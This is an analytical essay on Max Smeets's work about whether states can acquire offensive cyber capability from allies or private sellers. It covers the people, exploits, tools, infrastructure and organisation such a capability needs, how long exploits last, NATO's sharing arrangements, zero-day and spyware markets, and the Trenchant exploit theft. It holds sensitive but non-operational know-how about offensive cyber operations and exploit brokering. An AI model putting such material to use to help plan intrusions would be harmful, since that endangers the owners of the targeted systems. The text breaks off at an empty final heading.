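# Max Smeets on whether states can buy or be given offensive cyber capability

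## What an offensive cyber capability consists of

An offensive cyber capability is everything a state needs to break into other parties' computer systems and spy or cause damage there. Smeets (2022) reports in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* that by 2022 more than 40 states had publicly set up some form of military cyber command and at least a dozen more planned to. Most of these commands have few publicly known results. According to a count from Smeets's book, cited in American University's *Book Review*, only seven states have carried out operations meant to disrupt or destroy something: the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, North Korea, Iran and Israel.

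Max Smeets, a political scientist at the Center for Security Studies of ETH Zurich, has focused much of his work on this gap between commands and operations. A weaker state could try to close the gap by getting the missing parts from someone else. In the journal *Security Studies*, Smeets (2022) argued that even friendly states have little reason to hand over their code, which loses value when others use it. He extended the argument to private suppliers in *No Shortcuts*, published the same year.

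The figure of seven includes only operations that became public, so the true figure is probably higher. Chatham House, the London think tank, cites the scholar Lucas Kello's finding that perhaps no other field of security combines so much activity with so little knowledge among researchers. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets attributes part of this lack of knowledge to reliance on security firms, which write most of the reports on state hacking but see mainly their own clients' networks. Western firms have Western clients, so they are less likely to see operations by Western agencies, which mostly hack targets elsewhere. A firm that did find an allied counter-terrorism operation might well keep quiet. Still, the true figure is unlikely to be anywhere near 40, since some commands are publicly known to have been idle. The Dutch command, for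 example, had never deployed independently by the time of the interview.

Smeets argues that many states could not mount a serious cyber operation if they tried. He accepts that governments may also hold back because they doubt an operation would achieve anything or because the law forbids it.

### Espionage operations and effect operations

A cyber espionage operation collects information, and if it succeeds, the victim never finds out. *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons*, published in The National Interest, describes a cyber effect operation as one that seeks to disrupt, deny, degrade or destroy. The victim of an effect operation usually finds out at once. For example, the hackers linked to the Iranian government who wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco cannot have expected to stay hidden.

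Espionage and effect operations can overlap. Spies sometimes wipe files to cover their tracks, and a military unit may steal data before it damages anything. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel reportedly used to destroy centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, was an effect operation, but its makers disguised the sabotage by making the failures seem random. Iran dismissed some of its own scientists as incompetent.

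Still, the distinction between effects and espionage matters in practice. In the West, militaries are generally responsible for effects and intelligence services for espionage. Visible damage also prompts investigation, so an attacker is more likely to lose the use of its code after an effect operation. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets suggests this short working life as a possible reason why states use destructive capabilities so much less than espionage ones.

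Some effect operations are easier than others. On Hear This Idea, Smeets compares them to stealing a handbag from a car. Anybody with a hammer can smash the window of a parked car on a dark street and run. Stealing the bag from one particular car at two in the afternoon, while somebody is driving it, requires a different sort of organization. His book similarly separates tools-based targeting, where the attacker hits whatever its existing tools can get into, from target-based operations, where the attacker picks the target and then builds what it needs to attack it. American University's reviewer explains that states with modest capabilities and few legal constraints lean towards tools-based targeting. Western commands mostly have to run target-based operations, which must produce a set effect at a set time, with some assurance beforehand that nothing else will break.

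### The five elements

The *Security Studies* article introduced a framework for sorting out what such work requires: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organization, or PETIO for short.

The people include analysts who look for flaws in software, developers who write the code and operators who use it, all of whom fit the popular image of a hacker. Smeets also lists testers, system administrators, and staff who register accounts and buy what the unit does not make itself. Targeteers nominate targets, estimate collateral damage and check for clashes with other operations. Linguists and country specialists help work out how people in the target network will react. The list also includes lawyers. When US Cyber Command planned Operation Glowing Symphony, its 2016 campaign against the Islamic State's use of the internet, legal experts helped specify the notification plan, the mission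 checklist and the authorization process.

Some of the work is done away from a computer. For Stuxnet, the United States and Israel mapped the Natanz plant and built a replica with centrifuges from Gaddafi's Libya. This required nuclear scientists. Dutch intelligence recruited a mole who posed as a mechanic and gathered information that helped the two countries update and install the malware.

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software or hardware to gain, keep or extend access to a system. Smeets sorts exploits by whether the product's maker knows about the flaw and has fixed it. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the maker does not know about. An unpatched N-day exploit uses a flaw that the maker knows about but has not fixed. A patched N-day exploit uses a flaw for which a fix exists, so it works only on machines whose owners have not installed the fix. Such machines are plentiful,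 especially in industry. According to Smeets, vendors take 150 days on average to patch flaws in the control systems that run plants and grids, and operators are then slow to install the patches. Attackers often need to chain several exploits, for instance one to get in and another to gain administrator rights.

Tools are the rest of the code. The National Interest defines them broadly, as code for creating, debugging, maintaining or otherwise supporting programs. One example is a wiper, which erases the data on a server. Some tools are custom-made and others are ordinary products. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, gives the example of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing an organization's defences, which attackers may buy, steal or crack. Tools can also be simple. Early in the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian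 units treated wipers as almost disposable, quickly writing a crude one for a single purpose and then writing another. The security expert Dan Geer, whom Smeets quotes, thinks it is harder to know what a tool will encounter when it arrives, and how to cope with it, than to find an exploitable flaw.

An offensive cyber capability consists largely of infrastructure, which Smeets divides into two kinds. One is control infrastructure, which attackers use to run a live operation. It includes the domain names of phishing sites and the command-and-control servers through which operators send instructions to infected machines and extract data. Attackers generally abandon it after a failure. A single server may be enough, but the Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election.

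Preparatory infrastructure lasts beyond any one operation. Much of it consists of maps of foreign networks and databases of possible targets. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, keeps a database on the computers of engineers and administrators who run networks around the world. Smeets illustrates what patient groundwork can achieve with GCHQ's break-in at Belgacom, a Belgian telecoms company whose customers included the European Commission and the European Parliament. The agency worked inwards in stages in 2010 and 2011 until it reached the core of the company's network.

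A cyber range, a simulated network on which operators train and developers test code before using it on a real target, is also preparatory infrastructure. A state can buy one. The French company Thales built a range for the Dutch Defence Cyber Command in 2016. But a small range imitates real networks poorly, which limits the practice it provides, and Smeets treats heavy investment in a range as one of the better outward signs of a capable force. Exercises also provide limited practice. ETH Zurich's *Max Willem Eline Smeets*, a list of his publications with summaries, includes a study of Locked Shields, the largest international cyber defence exercise. He found that the two-day event suits sudden attacks but gives little practice in planning long campaigns.

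Organization covers how a state arranges the other four elements and what it allows them to be used for. The Dutch command is not allowed to operate in peacetime, even to spy, because espionage belongs to the intelligence services. In a case study of the command, Smeets concludes that a command without day-to-day operations will have trouble recruiting, training and keeping skilled people. The Dutch government cannot buy a different mandate from a supplier. Emily Otto, who spent a decade in military threat intelligence and cyber operations, complains of outdated laws, rigid organizations and limited resources among NATO members more widely.

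Britain's National Cyber Force brings military and intelligence work closer together, which Smeets thinks may give operators a daily mission and a reason to stay. He also thinks that making the two harder to distinguish raises the risk of exposure and may alarm other states into hacking back for early warning. American University's reviewer doubts they would hack back, arguing that a frightened state cannot quickly build tools against a specific opponent.

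### How much zero-days matter

Smeets ranks people first because somebody has to find the flaws, write the tools and judge when to use them. Skill is also hard to count and easy to lose. He told Hear This Idea that the number of F-35s in an air force gives a rough idea of its strength, whereas 500 hackers could represent almost any level of capability, and that a team that carried out a difficult operation might be unable to repeat it ten years later with the same members. He ranks exploits perhaps last, although they get most of the attention.

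Smeets draws especially on Rob Joyce, who in January 2016 headed Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA). In a rare public talk in San Francisco (reported by Motherboard), Joyce rejected the idea that states rely mainly on zero-days and said that "persistence and focus will get you in". According to The Register (2016), he named known but unpatched flaws as a common way in. Schneier (2016) noted in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* that Joyce also considered stealing credentials more fruitful than using zero-days. Smeets concludes that an attacker who knows a network better than its owner does will seldom need anything exotic.

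Joyce's remark is limited evidence because he was talking about large networks, especially corporate ones. Stuxnet, which had to reach one guarded plant, used four zero-days, as Good Morning America pointed out in its report on the talk. Joyce also had a reason to downplay zero-days, since critics were accusing the NSA of hoarding flaws it should report. Schneier, one of those critics, repeated the agency's assurance that it did not rely on them and added a dry "very much, anyway". The hoard may have been small. Jason Healey of Columbia University estimated in 2016 that the US government was probably keeping dozens of zero-days a year, not hundreds. But the Atlantic Council describes an international market in zero-day exploits where government customers prefer complete chains, so somebody in those governments must think they are worth the money.

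Smeets overstates his main example of a known vulnerability being enough for an effective attack. In December 2016 Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, attacked Ukraine's power grid with malware known as CrashOverride or Industroyer. Smeets writes that the attackers blacked out large parts of the country by exploiting a known vulnerability in Siemens SIPROTEC relays, which protect grid equipment. The blackout was much smaller. According to OT Security Notes (2026), it involved one substation in the Kyiv region and about 200 megawatts, lasted one hour, and affected roughly a fifth of the city's power consumption. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) calls the direct effects "rather unimpressive" given what the malware could have done.

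The relay flaw did not cause the blackout either. The malware had a separate module for controlling circuit breakers, as SecurityWeek describes, and the relay exploit was an additional tool, probably part of an attempt at physical damage. That attempt failed, according to Dragos, an industrial security firm. Slowik (2018) traced the failure to the developers, who had written the target relays' addresses into the program but converted them wrongly, so that it tried to contact reversed addresses.

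The example supports Smeets's ranking, though for a different reason than his. The relay flaw had been public since 2015. Sandworm was able to cut the power because its people knew how to operate the substation's breakers, and the more ambitious half of the attack failed because of a mistake that a test on a decent replica would probably have caught.

The best evidence on the other side comes from two attacks in 2017. In May, North Korean state hackers released WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted organizations around the world, including Britain's National Health Service. In June, Sandworm released NotPetya through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used. NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims had no way to decrypt their files. It spread far beyond Ukraine and did billions of dollars of damage. Both attacks used EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows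 that had leaked from the NSA. Smeets agreed on the podcast Hear This Idea that without the leaked American tools, the damage would probably not have spread nearly so widely. His interviewer noted that North Korea had managed nothing on that scale since, which suggests that the exploit was the scarce part.

EternalBlue was a patched N-day by the time of WannaCry and NotPetya, since Microsoft had released a fix in March 2017. The attacks are therefore better evidence of the reach of an unusually good exploit than of what zero-days can do. Smeets makes a similar point in his reply, where he distinguishes a flaw in software that runs on computers everywhere from a flaw in an obscure browser. Even with the best exploit, attackers still have to extend their access, avoid detection and deliver something that works. North Korea did these later steps badly, and WannaCry earned very little money.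 NotPetya hit Russian organizations as well as foreign ones, and Smeets is not sure that its makers expected consequences on that scale.

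## Why states seldom give each other exploits and tools

Smeets's article in *Security Studies* sets out why he thinks states have little incentive to give each other exploits and tools, even though handing over the code is technically trivial. An exploit fits in a text file, according to Vice's *It's Time to Stop Comparing Exploits to Physical Weapons*, and the supplier keeps its own copy. Economists call this jointness of supply, meaning that supplying many users costs about as much as supplying one. If cost were the only consideration, allies would be expected to swap code constantly, and a new cyber command could start work with another state's arsenal.

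### How one state's use costs another

Exploits and tools are transitory. They lose their usefulness when somebody patches the flaw or detects the code, and each use gives defenders another chance to do so. If a state gives its partner an exploit and the partner gets caught using it, both may lose it. In The National Interest, Smeets therefore calls exploits and tools rivalrous goods, meaning that use by one party reduces their value to another. Most digital goods, such as spreadsheet programs, work just as well however many people use them.

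Defenders also learn how the attacker works. Smeets observes that Russia has unintentionally taught Ukraine a good deal about Russian methods by attacking it since 2014.

Some code lasts much longer than other code. In *A Matter of Time*, Smeets attributes the differences to the type of flaw, the means of access, the payload (the part that does the damage), and who is attacking and defending. Code tends to have a shorter life if it does visible damage or if the victim is technically advanced, and so more likely to spot and report it. The attacker has some control over this, since an exploit that works on a huge number of machines tends to last longer if its owner uses it on only a few valuable ones.

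Good public data on how long zero-day exploits last is hard to find. Threatpost cites an average of 312 days for a zero-day attack, from work by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras. RAND, the American research organization, had trouble with both the number and quality of sources when it gathered open data on exploit lifespans for a US Marine Corps model.

A hypothetical example, not taken from Smeets, shows how much sharing can shorten an exploit's useful life. Suppose defenders have a constant 5% chance each month of discovering a state's exploit, which gives it an expected life of 1/0.05, or 20 months. The state then gives a copy to a partner, whose use adds an independent 10% monthly chance of discovery. The probability that neither user exposes the exploit in a given month is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The monthly chance of discovery therefore rises to 14.5%, and the expected life falls to about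 7 months, so the supplier loses about 13 months of expected use.

The result depends heavily on what the partner does with its copy:

| Partner's use | Monthly chance of discovery it adds | Combined monthly chance | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 20 months |
| Quiet espionage against a few targets | 1% | about 6% | about 17 months |
| Wider or less careful use | 10% | 14.5% | about 7 months |
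| Visible effect operation | 50% | 52.5% | about 2 months |

The argument against sharing is strongest for code that would otherwise last a long time. If defenders already had a 30% chance of finding an exploit each month, its expected life would be 3.3 months, and a partner adding a separate 10% chance would cut that only to 2.7. A state loses little by handing over an exploit that it expects to lose soon anyway, though the recipient doesn't gain much either.

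A weak state that relied on donated exploits and tools would therefore need a steady supply of replacements, and the supplier would have to keep deciding to send them. Smeets concludes in *A Matter of Time* that the short life of cyberweapons benefits great powers, which makes sense if they can replace what they lose more easily.

An exploit can still work after it is discovered, although the example assumes otherwise. Hall and Rowe, in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, question the claim that a cyberweapon works only once. Before an exploit stops working, the target has to detect the attack, find the flaw and analyse the code, and somebody has to write a patch and get it installed. EternalBlue did enormous damage after Microsoft had fixed the flaw. A supplier whose partner gets caught may therefore still have a weapon that works on unpatched machines.

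Some operations do not depend on software flaws. *Cyber Disarmament* (2026) lists social engineering, badly configured systems and compromised suppliers among the ways attackers could still get in if governments disclosed every flaw they knew of. But a target that notices these routes can often close them too, for instance by changing a password or retraining an employee.

### Tracking, blame and trust

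Smeets also lists the "potential for operational tracking" among the reasons not to transfer code. A partner with a copy of a tool could use it to recognize the supplier's other operations, and so could a victim who catches the partner using the tool.

The victim might also blame the wrong state. If a partner uses a customized American tool, investigators may conclude that the United States carried out the attack. Smeets regards this mostly as a reason against sharing, but it can be an advantage, because a victim who can't tell which of two states attacked it will find it harder to retaliate. The supplier would have to accept being a suspect in operations it didn't choose.

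According to American University's review of *No Shortcuts*, Smeets thinks a transfer makes sense only if the states agree on how to use the asset and the recipient can't turn it against the provider. The reviewer thinks Smeets underplays how often allies could meet the second condition. Many programs are common in an adversary's country and rare elsewhere, so allies could pool exploits for them without endangering themselves. The reviewer's example is M.E.Doc, the accounting program used to launch the NotPetya attack.

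The idea is reasonable, but NotPetya, which spread far beyond Ukraine, is a poor example of it. Even if an exploit could never hurt the allies' own networks, one ally could still use it up, so they would need to agree on who uses it, against which target and when. That means telling each other about targets, which intelligence services hate doing.

### Why espionage is easier to share

Smeets expects states to share more for espionage than for effect operations. The table shows part of the reason. A partner that uses an exploit to spy quietly shortens the exploit's expected life by about three months, compared with about 18 months for a partner that uses it to break something.

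The supplier can also benefit, because knowing how its partner collects intelligence makes it easier to piggyback on the results. In the quiet case above, this would offset the supplier's loss if the partner's collection were worth about a fifth as much to the supplier each month as the supplier's own. That seems achievable for a close ally with access to different places.

Allied intelligence services have another reason to talk to each other: they may be inside the same network. Two pieces of malware on one machine are more likely to attract attention than one, and the discovery of either could expose both. Services that want to keep listening for years therefore have a strong interest in avoiding clashes.

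Effect operations create a worse version of this problem. A military unit may want to attack through the same flaw that an intelligence agency is using to spy, and the attack would probably end the spying. *Five good reasons for NATO’s pragmatic approach to offensive cyberspace operations* (2022) suggests that this is one reason the head of US Cyber Command also runs the NSA, because one person can weigh both interests with full knowledge of the details. Even so, American agencies have had trouble avoiding interference with each other's operations. Thirty allies would have to coordinate without a common boss, and each would have to reveal where it was spying.

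### Teaching instead of giving

Arms exporters usually do the opposite. Selling fighter jets to an ally does not make a country's own jets much less effective, so it willingly delivers finished aircraft. It may also share the basic engineering knowledge needed to reproduce an existing design. It is much less willing to teach the buyer how to adapt the technology or develop something better, because the buyer would then need fewer foreign jets and might become a threat.

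Smeets argues that with cyber capabilities, the supplier should guard the finished product and be readier to share the know-how. He expects states to pass on three of the PETIO elements, namely expertise, infrastructure and organizational capacity, because helping with these doesn't use up the supplier's own code. One of his examples is a course in fuzzing, which finds flaws by automatically feeding a program huge amounts of input to see what breaks it. The trainees then look for their own exploits. He thinks states would give even this kind of help only to governments they trust.

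Teaching can also put a state's own exploits at risk. A graduate of the fuzzing course might find a flaw that the teacher's agency has been exploiting for years, and then get caught using it. Teaching also takes up the time of experienced people, whom Smeets considers the most important part of a cyber force, while copying code takes almost none. Smeets explains why states would prefer to share skills, but his argument is no reason to expect that they will share many.

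Smeets's example of shared infrastructure is the cyber range that Thales built for the Dutch command. Shephard Media's *Thales to set up Dutch Cyber Range* (2016) reported that the range would simulate attacks on weapon systems and satellite links, and that the Dutch would also test offensive tactics there. Instructors would be able to pause an exercise and review what had happened. Thales already worked for the Dutch military, securing its NATO communication links.

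All of this fits the theory, but a company sold the range, and companies have different incentives from states. The sale is therefore weak evidence of what the French government would give the Dutch government.

### How NATO shares effects without sharing code

NATO is a better test because it is probably the large group of states most likely to pool exploits and tools. Its members have planned wars together for decades, and by 2022 more than half of them had offensive cyber capabilities or were acquiring them.

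NATO instead has an arrangement called "sovereign cyber effects, provided voluntarily by Allies". A member offers to produce a result, such as disabling a system, in support of a NATO operation. If NATO approves, the member carries out the cyber operation under its own command. In principle, the other allies never learn which software it used, which targets it hit or when, and they may not learn whether it worked.

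At least nine states have signed up to the scheme. On Hear This Idea, Smeets said he considers membership a very weak sign of capability. A government can make the pledge without showing anyone what it has.

David Bailey, a legal adviser to the US Army's cyber command, liked the idea but expected the level of coordination that militaries are used to would be hard to reach. *Five good reasons* illustrates the difficulty with an air raid. One ally offers to shut down the enemy's air defences by hacking them, and another has to decide whether to send its pilots. To judge the risk, the second ally needs to know how the hack works and how good the intelligence behind it is, but the first has strong reasons to keep that secret. The second can either trust the first or bomb the air defences instead, and bombing becomes more attractive the more pilots it could lose.

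Ordinary intelligence is easier to share because a government can tell its allies that an enemy ship will sail at midnight without revealing how it knows. But allies can't judge whether a hack will work or is legal from a description of the intended result.

The arrangement, in which members contribute to a common operation without giving away the code, is what one would expect from Smeets's theory, but also from several others. Governments might be protecting their intelligence sources, which they would have reason to do whether or not code wears out. They also disagree about how international law applies to cyberattacks, so some may prefer not to know exactly what an ally is doing.

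The United States, Britain and France are allies, but each keeps strict national control over the use of its nuclear weapons, even though one country's warheads would still work after another fired some. States evidently have reasons other than rivalry for keeping control of powerful weapons. Allies are more secretive about offensive cyber capabilities. NATO planners know roughly which nuclear weapons members have and what those weapons would do, but they probably know very little about members' exploits and tools. This secrecy makes sense if an exploit stops working once the opponent hears about it.

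Simple tools are a bigger problem for the theory. Some military hacking tools resemble commercial or criminal malware, and a supplier would lose little by sharing them. If rivalry were the main obstacle, allies should be sharing these tools, but *Five good reasons* finds little sign of this in the limited public record. In the campaign against the Islamic State, the coalition struggled to coordinate even trivial cyber operations, probably because the Americans classified too much. The article suggests that this may be partly due to the habits of intelligence services, where most of these capabilities developed. Those habits can change, so allies may eventually share simple tools even if they never share their best ones.

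NATO is more generous with training, as Smeets would expect. More than 1,000 people took part in Locked Shields in 2019, and the centre that organizes it also runs Crossed Swords, which trains people to break into systems. But in a study of Locked Shields, Smeets found that advanced technical skills were difficult to teach in a virtual environment. He also saw a tension in using a competition to promote collective defence. The clearer benefits were practice in communicating and the chance to experiment with things like team size.

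The United States could help Ukraine by sharing its specialists' skills without handing over offensive code. From December 2021 to February 2022, American specialists on a "hunt forward" mission in Ukraine searched the country's networks for intruders with its government's consent. After the invasion, US Cyber Command also carried out its own offensive operations, which NATO's cyber operations centre neither requested nor coordinated.

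### Stuxnet and other joint work

Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly worked on together, is an apparent exception, but Washington had a specific reason to involve Israel. *The Strategic Promise of Offensive Cyber Operations* (Smeets, 2018) draws on the journalist David Sanger's account of the American motives. Washington wanted to set back Iran's nuclear programme and to convince the Israelis that Stuxnet was a better way of doing so than an airstrike, which might have started another war in the Middle East.

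The usual objection to sharing was also weaker. The two countries were running one campaign against one plant, so neither was using the same code elsewhere and adding to the risk of discovery. Much of the code was written for particular centrifuges, so neither country gave up many other opportunities by using it at Natanz. The four zero-days were a sacrifice, but the United States would have risked them even if it had acted alone.

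Stuxnet satisfies Smeets's condition that the partners agree on how to use the asset, but it did less well at not harming its makers. The malware escaped from Natanz and infected computers around the world, including in the United States, where it didn't set off its payload but still cost money to clean up. The makers also lost the advantage of surprise. Smeets said on Hear This Idea that if Iranian centrifuges started failing again, the engineers would immediately suspect a cyberattack.

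The case shows how much two states can do together when they want the same thing badly enough. It is still compatible with Smeets's argument about transfers, because giving a partner code to use as it likes is different from working together, and riskier.

A less famous case in the 2018 article would be harder for Smeets to explain. In September 2007, Israeli jets bombed a nuclear reactor in Syria while Syria's air defence system showed its operators a false picture of the sky. Israel allegedly achieved this with Suter, a program developed by the arms company BAE Systems. If so, Israel used a foreign company's tool in an effect operation, where Smeets considers the incentives for transfer weakest. The allegation does not establish whether another government handed over the program.

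### How much sharing stays hidden

The public record is a poor guide to how often states share code, because outsiders can study only the cases that are discovered. Stuxnet became famous because it spread beyond its target, but two intelligence services could use the same exploit for five years without anyone catching them. Smeets thinks the incentives to share are strongest when close partners carry out quiet espionage together, so the sharing he considers most likely is also the hardest to detect.

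Smeets has never had a security clearance, and he told Hear This Idea that former officials sometimes approach him after a talk to say that he would change his conclusions if he knew what they had planned. He also described how agencies acquire a reputation among insiders. Somebody might mention that "we've been sharing this or that with this agency" and that it has worked well. "This or that" could mean exploits or intelligence reports.

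Hidden sharing is most likely within the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It has far fewer members than NATO and a long-established system for exchanging secrets. *Five good reasons* accepts that coordination would be easier there but argues that even such close partners would face hard choices about what to reveal.

The evidence from NATO is therefore much stronger for the claim that members have no common arsenal than for the claim that two or three trusted services never swap exploits. A state outside those small circles is in a weak position whether or not such swaps happen. The Atlantic Council reports that the private market has driven new offensive programs in states that could not rely on allied services for tools, expertise or instruction. If that is right, some governments have had trouble getting even the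 training that Smeets expects states to share more willingly than exploits and tools, and have turned to private sellers instead.

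## What the exploit and spyware markets sell

Private sellers offer governments anything from a single exploit to a complete spying system with training and technical support. Much of what outsiders know about prices and contracts comes from leaks, court cases and anonymous interviews. DeSombre Bernsen's *Crash (exploit) and burn* (2025), written for the Atlantic Council, draws on about thirty experts from hacking companies, Western governments and security research, many of them her current or former colleagues. For *Mythical Beasts*, Roberts, Graham and Renwick-Archibold (2026) held two roundtables in late 2025 and interviewed insiders individually, including some who broker deals. People in the trade have reasons to complain about middlemen and slow government buyers, so their figures are best read as rough.

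### From the researcher to the government

The chain starts with a researcher who looks for a flaw in a product, often by reading its code. The researcher then has to establish whether the flaw is useful to an attacker, how reliably the exploit works and on which versions. An exploit for a widely used product can take six to eighteen months of full-time work. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees guessed that thousands of people worldwide can do this, but only a few hundred could be trained to do it well.

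Finding a customer is also difficult. A researcher without government contacts usually sells to an exploit broker, a firm or person that buys exploits and resells them, sometimes to another broker. A former White House cyber official told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market might sell a good bug for $100,000 when the final customer might pay $750,000 to $1 million for it.

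Insiders told Roberts and colleagues that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15% to the price. Even at 15%, an exploit would have to change hands more than 14 times to go from $100,000 to $750,000, so these markups can't explain the gap. Most of the difference probably either goes to whoever buys first from an uninformed researcher or pays for testing the exploit and combining it with others.

A government can test whether an exploit works, but the product's maker may fix the flaw during testing. The government can't easily check where the exploit came from or who else has it. Two researchers sometimes find the same flaw independently, which the trade calls a bug collision. If a government catches somebody else using an exploit it bought, it has to rely on the seller's word that this was a collision and not a second sale.

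The next seller is often a spyware vendor, which sells a ready-made system for breaking into and monitoring devices. The vendor combines several exploits into a chain, then adds the malware that does the spying and the servers that control it. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, is the best-known example. Customers get the system as a black box, so they can do little to check which exploits it uses or how many other governments depend on them.

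Many vendors sell through resellers, which may add training, technical support and adaptation to local conditions. Resellers of Predator, spyware from a group of companies called Intellexa, have run training centres, provided data analysis and operated front companies to ship the product. One reseller, MATIC, added nearly $1.5 million to the price when it sold Pegasus to Poland's anti-corruption bureau. Some Mexican resellers wrote contracts so vague that they hid both the product and its maker.

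### Why vendors want more customers

A state that gives away an exploit puts its own operations at risk, but a vendor mainly risks the cost of replacing the exploit, because it doesn't use it to spy. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance a month of exposing an exploit, as in the earlier example of quiet espionage, and nothing else can expose it. With one customer, the exploit lasts 100 months on average. With 20 customers, the monthly chance of exposure is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and the exploit lasts about five and a half months on average.

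If a replacement costs $2 million, one more customer adds at most 1% of that, or $20,000, to the vendor's expected monthly costs. The vendor gains from accepting anyone who pays more than that each month. Existing customers bear the rest of the damage, because exposure may end their operations and alert their targets. They could punish the vendor by leaving, but they would first have to find out how many other customers were using the same exploit.

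Contracts can reduce this conflict. Some American agencies insist on exclusivity so strongly that their suppliers avoid selling even unrelated exploits to other agencies. But an exclusive buyer has to cover the whole cost of the exploit, and a seller who cheats by reselling it can claim that someone else found the same bug independently. Roundtable participants told Roberts and colleagues that competition for the same few valuable exploits encourages brokers and resellers to sell one exploit to several vendors.

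Staged payment is easier to enforce. The buyer pays part of the price after confirming that the code works, and the rest later if it still works. This gives the seller a reason not to hand the exploit to somebody careless.

Some contracts go further and include replacement clauses. Under "access-as-a-service", the seller guarantees to maintain the product for a set period, so the customer buys continued access and the seller has to deal with patches. Some governments instead pay a flat annual fee for everything a company finds, which also hides which exploit they want. Continued support may be the market's biggest advantage over an ally, since a vendor is under contract and wants it renewed.

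### Who sells and who buys

In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace counted at least 74 governments that had bought spyware or digital forensics tools from companies. That is about ten times the number of states known to have carried out disruptive or destructive operations. Some of the 74 may have bought only forensics tools, which typically extract data from a device that the police already hold. In 2024 the Atlantic Council identified 49 vendors, along with 36 subsidiaries, 24 partner firms and 20 suppliers. DeSombre Bernsen thinks these are a small fraction of the total.

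Google offers some of the best evidence of how much hacking the vendors support. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited as zero-days in 2025. For the first time, they attributed more of them to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google attributed only 42 of the 90, with 18 going to vendors, 15 to state groups and nine to criminals.

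The vendors' lead of three zero-days is small and may result from how Google counts. Vendors concentrate on phones and browsers, and several of the exploit chains found in 2025 used three or more flaws, so a single chain could add three to the vendors' total. Google's count also includes only detected attacks. Still, vendors have clearly become a major source of zero-days. Since governments are their main customers, the figures probably mean that more states are buying exploits, not that states have lost interest in them.

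The market has many sellers but a narrow range of products. Buyers want ways into iPhones and Android phones, so brokers and resellers look for those and have little money for smaller bugs that could achieve the same result in another way. One participant told Roberts and colleagues that Israel was an exception, because researchers there can get funding to prove that less obvious methods work. State espionage groups have different priorities, and just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to them were in security products and devices at the edge of a network, such as routers.

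### How the United States and China buy

The United States builds some exploits itself and buys others, often through large defence contractors that pass work on to small firms. Many contracts are classified, so bidders need security clearances, which foreigners generally can't hold. But good researchers live all over the world. Only four of the 17 teams at Pwn2Own Ireland 2024, a leading contest for breaking into commercial products, were American. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said that small firms and foreigners often supply the US government anyway, through extra middlemen who charge a fee.

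American buyers also pay heavily for stealth. They may require repeated tests of how often an exploit fails, since a failed attempt can leave traces on the target. Some won't tell suppliers what they want to attack, so suppliers spend months on exploits that nobody buys. Flaws that the government buys go through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies decide whether to keep a flaw secret or report it to the product's maker. The government can therefore buy an exploit and then report the flaw it relies on, which lets the maker fix it, although an agency with an urgent need can get a waiver.

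DeSombre Bernsen writes that China outsources whole operations as well as the search for flaws. It uses shorter contracts and spreads the buying among many offices. It also keeps using exploits as N-days after the flaws become public. Since 2016 it has drawn in exploits from elsewhere in East Asia, partly to keep them from the Americans. Adam Kozy, who runs the research firm SinaCyber, told her that foreigners can offer bugs to the Chinese government relatively easily.

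She concludes that China's domestic supply is much larger than America's. Her account of Chinese buying is less certain, because her sources know the American system from the inside but the Chinese one mostly from the outside. Google's data fit her account, though. Charrier and colleagues attributed at least ten zero-days in 2025 to Chinese espionage groups, more than to any other state's groups, and they think these groups have become better at passing exploits to one another. If so, China accepts the risk that exploits will be discovered early so that more of its own hackers can use them.

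### How American exploits reached a Russian broker

Peter Williams, an Australian executive at Trenchant, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence contractor L3Harris, sells exploits and hacking tools to the US government and its allies.

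Brokers' contracts are rarely public, but Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* describes several from the court records. Williams contacted the broker, Operation Zero, in April 2022 under the name John Taylor. His first contract was worth about $240,000. A contract from December 2023 was worth $2 million, in line with a reward that Operation Zero had advertised publicly. The last, from June 2025, was worth $500,000, with $300,000 up front and two later payments of $100,000 each. In another deal, he agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month.

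Trenchant kept its code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams copied it onto a portable drive. In October 2024 the company learned that a foreign broker had one of its components, and it assigned an employee to investigate under Williams's supervision. Williams made his last sale while the FBI was investigating the theft.

Williams had no more control over the code than Trenchant did. He discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to Operation Zero, which suggests that Operation Zero had resold it. He kept selling after this discovery. Staged payment gave him a reason to protect the exploits he sold, but it did not restrain the buyer.

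His contracts totaled more than $4 million, while he estimated Trenchant's loss at about $35 million. The basis for that estimate is unclear, but a large gap would make sense if Trenchant could have sold the tools to trusted governments for years, whereas Operation Zero was buying from a stranger using a false name.

The case also complicates Smeets's account of allies not sharing their code. Trenchant's tools were for the United States and "select allies", and DeSombre Bernsen notes that companies selling to Washington can often sell to the rest of the Five Eyes without much concern. Allies that would hesitate to give each other an exploit may therefore be buying the same one from the same supplier. They would still run the risks of sharing, but the company would handle the transfer and their payments would help fund a replacement.

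### The second-hand trade

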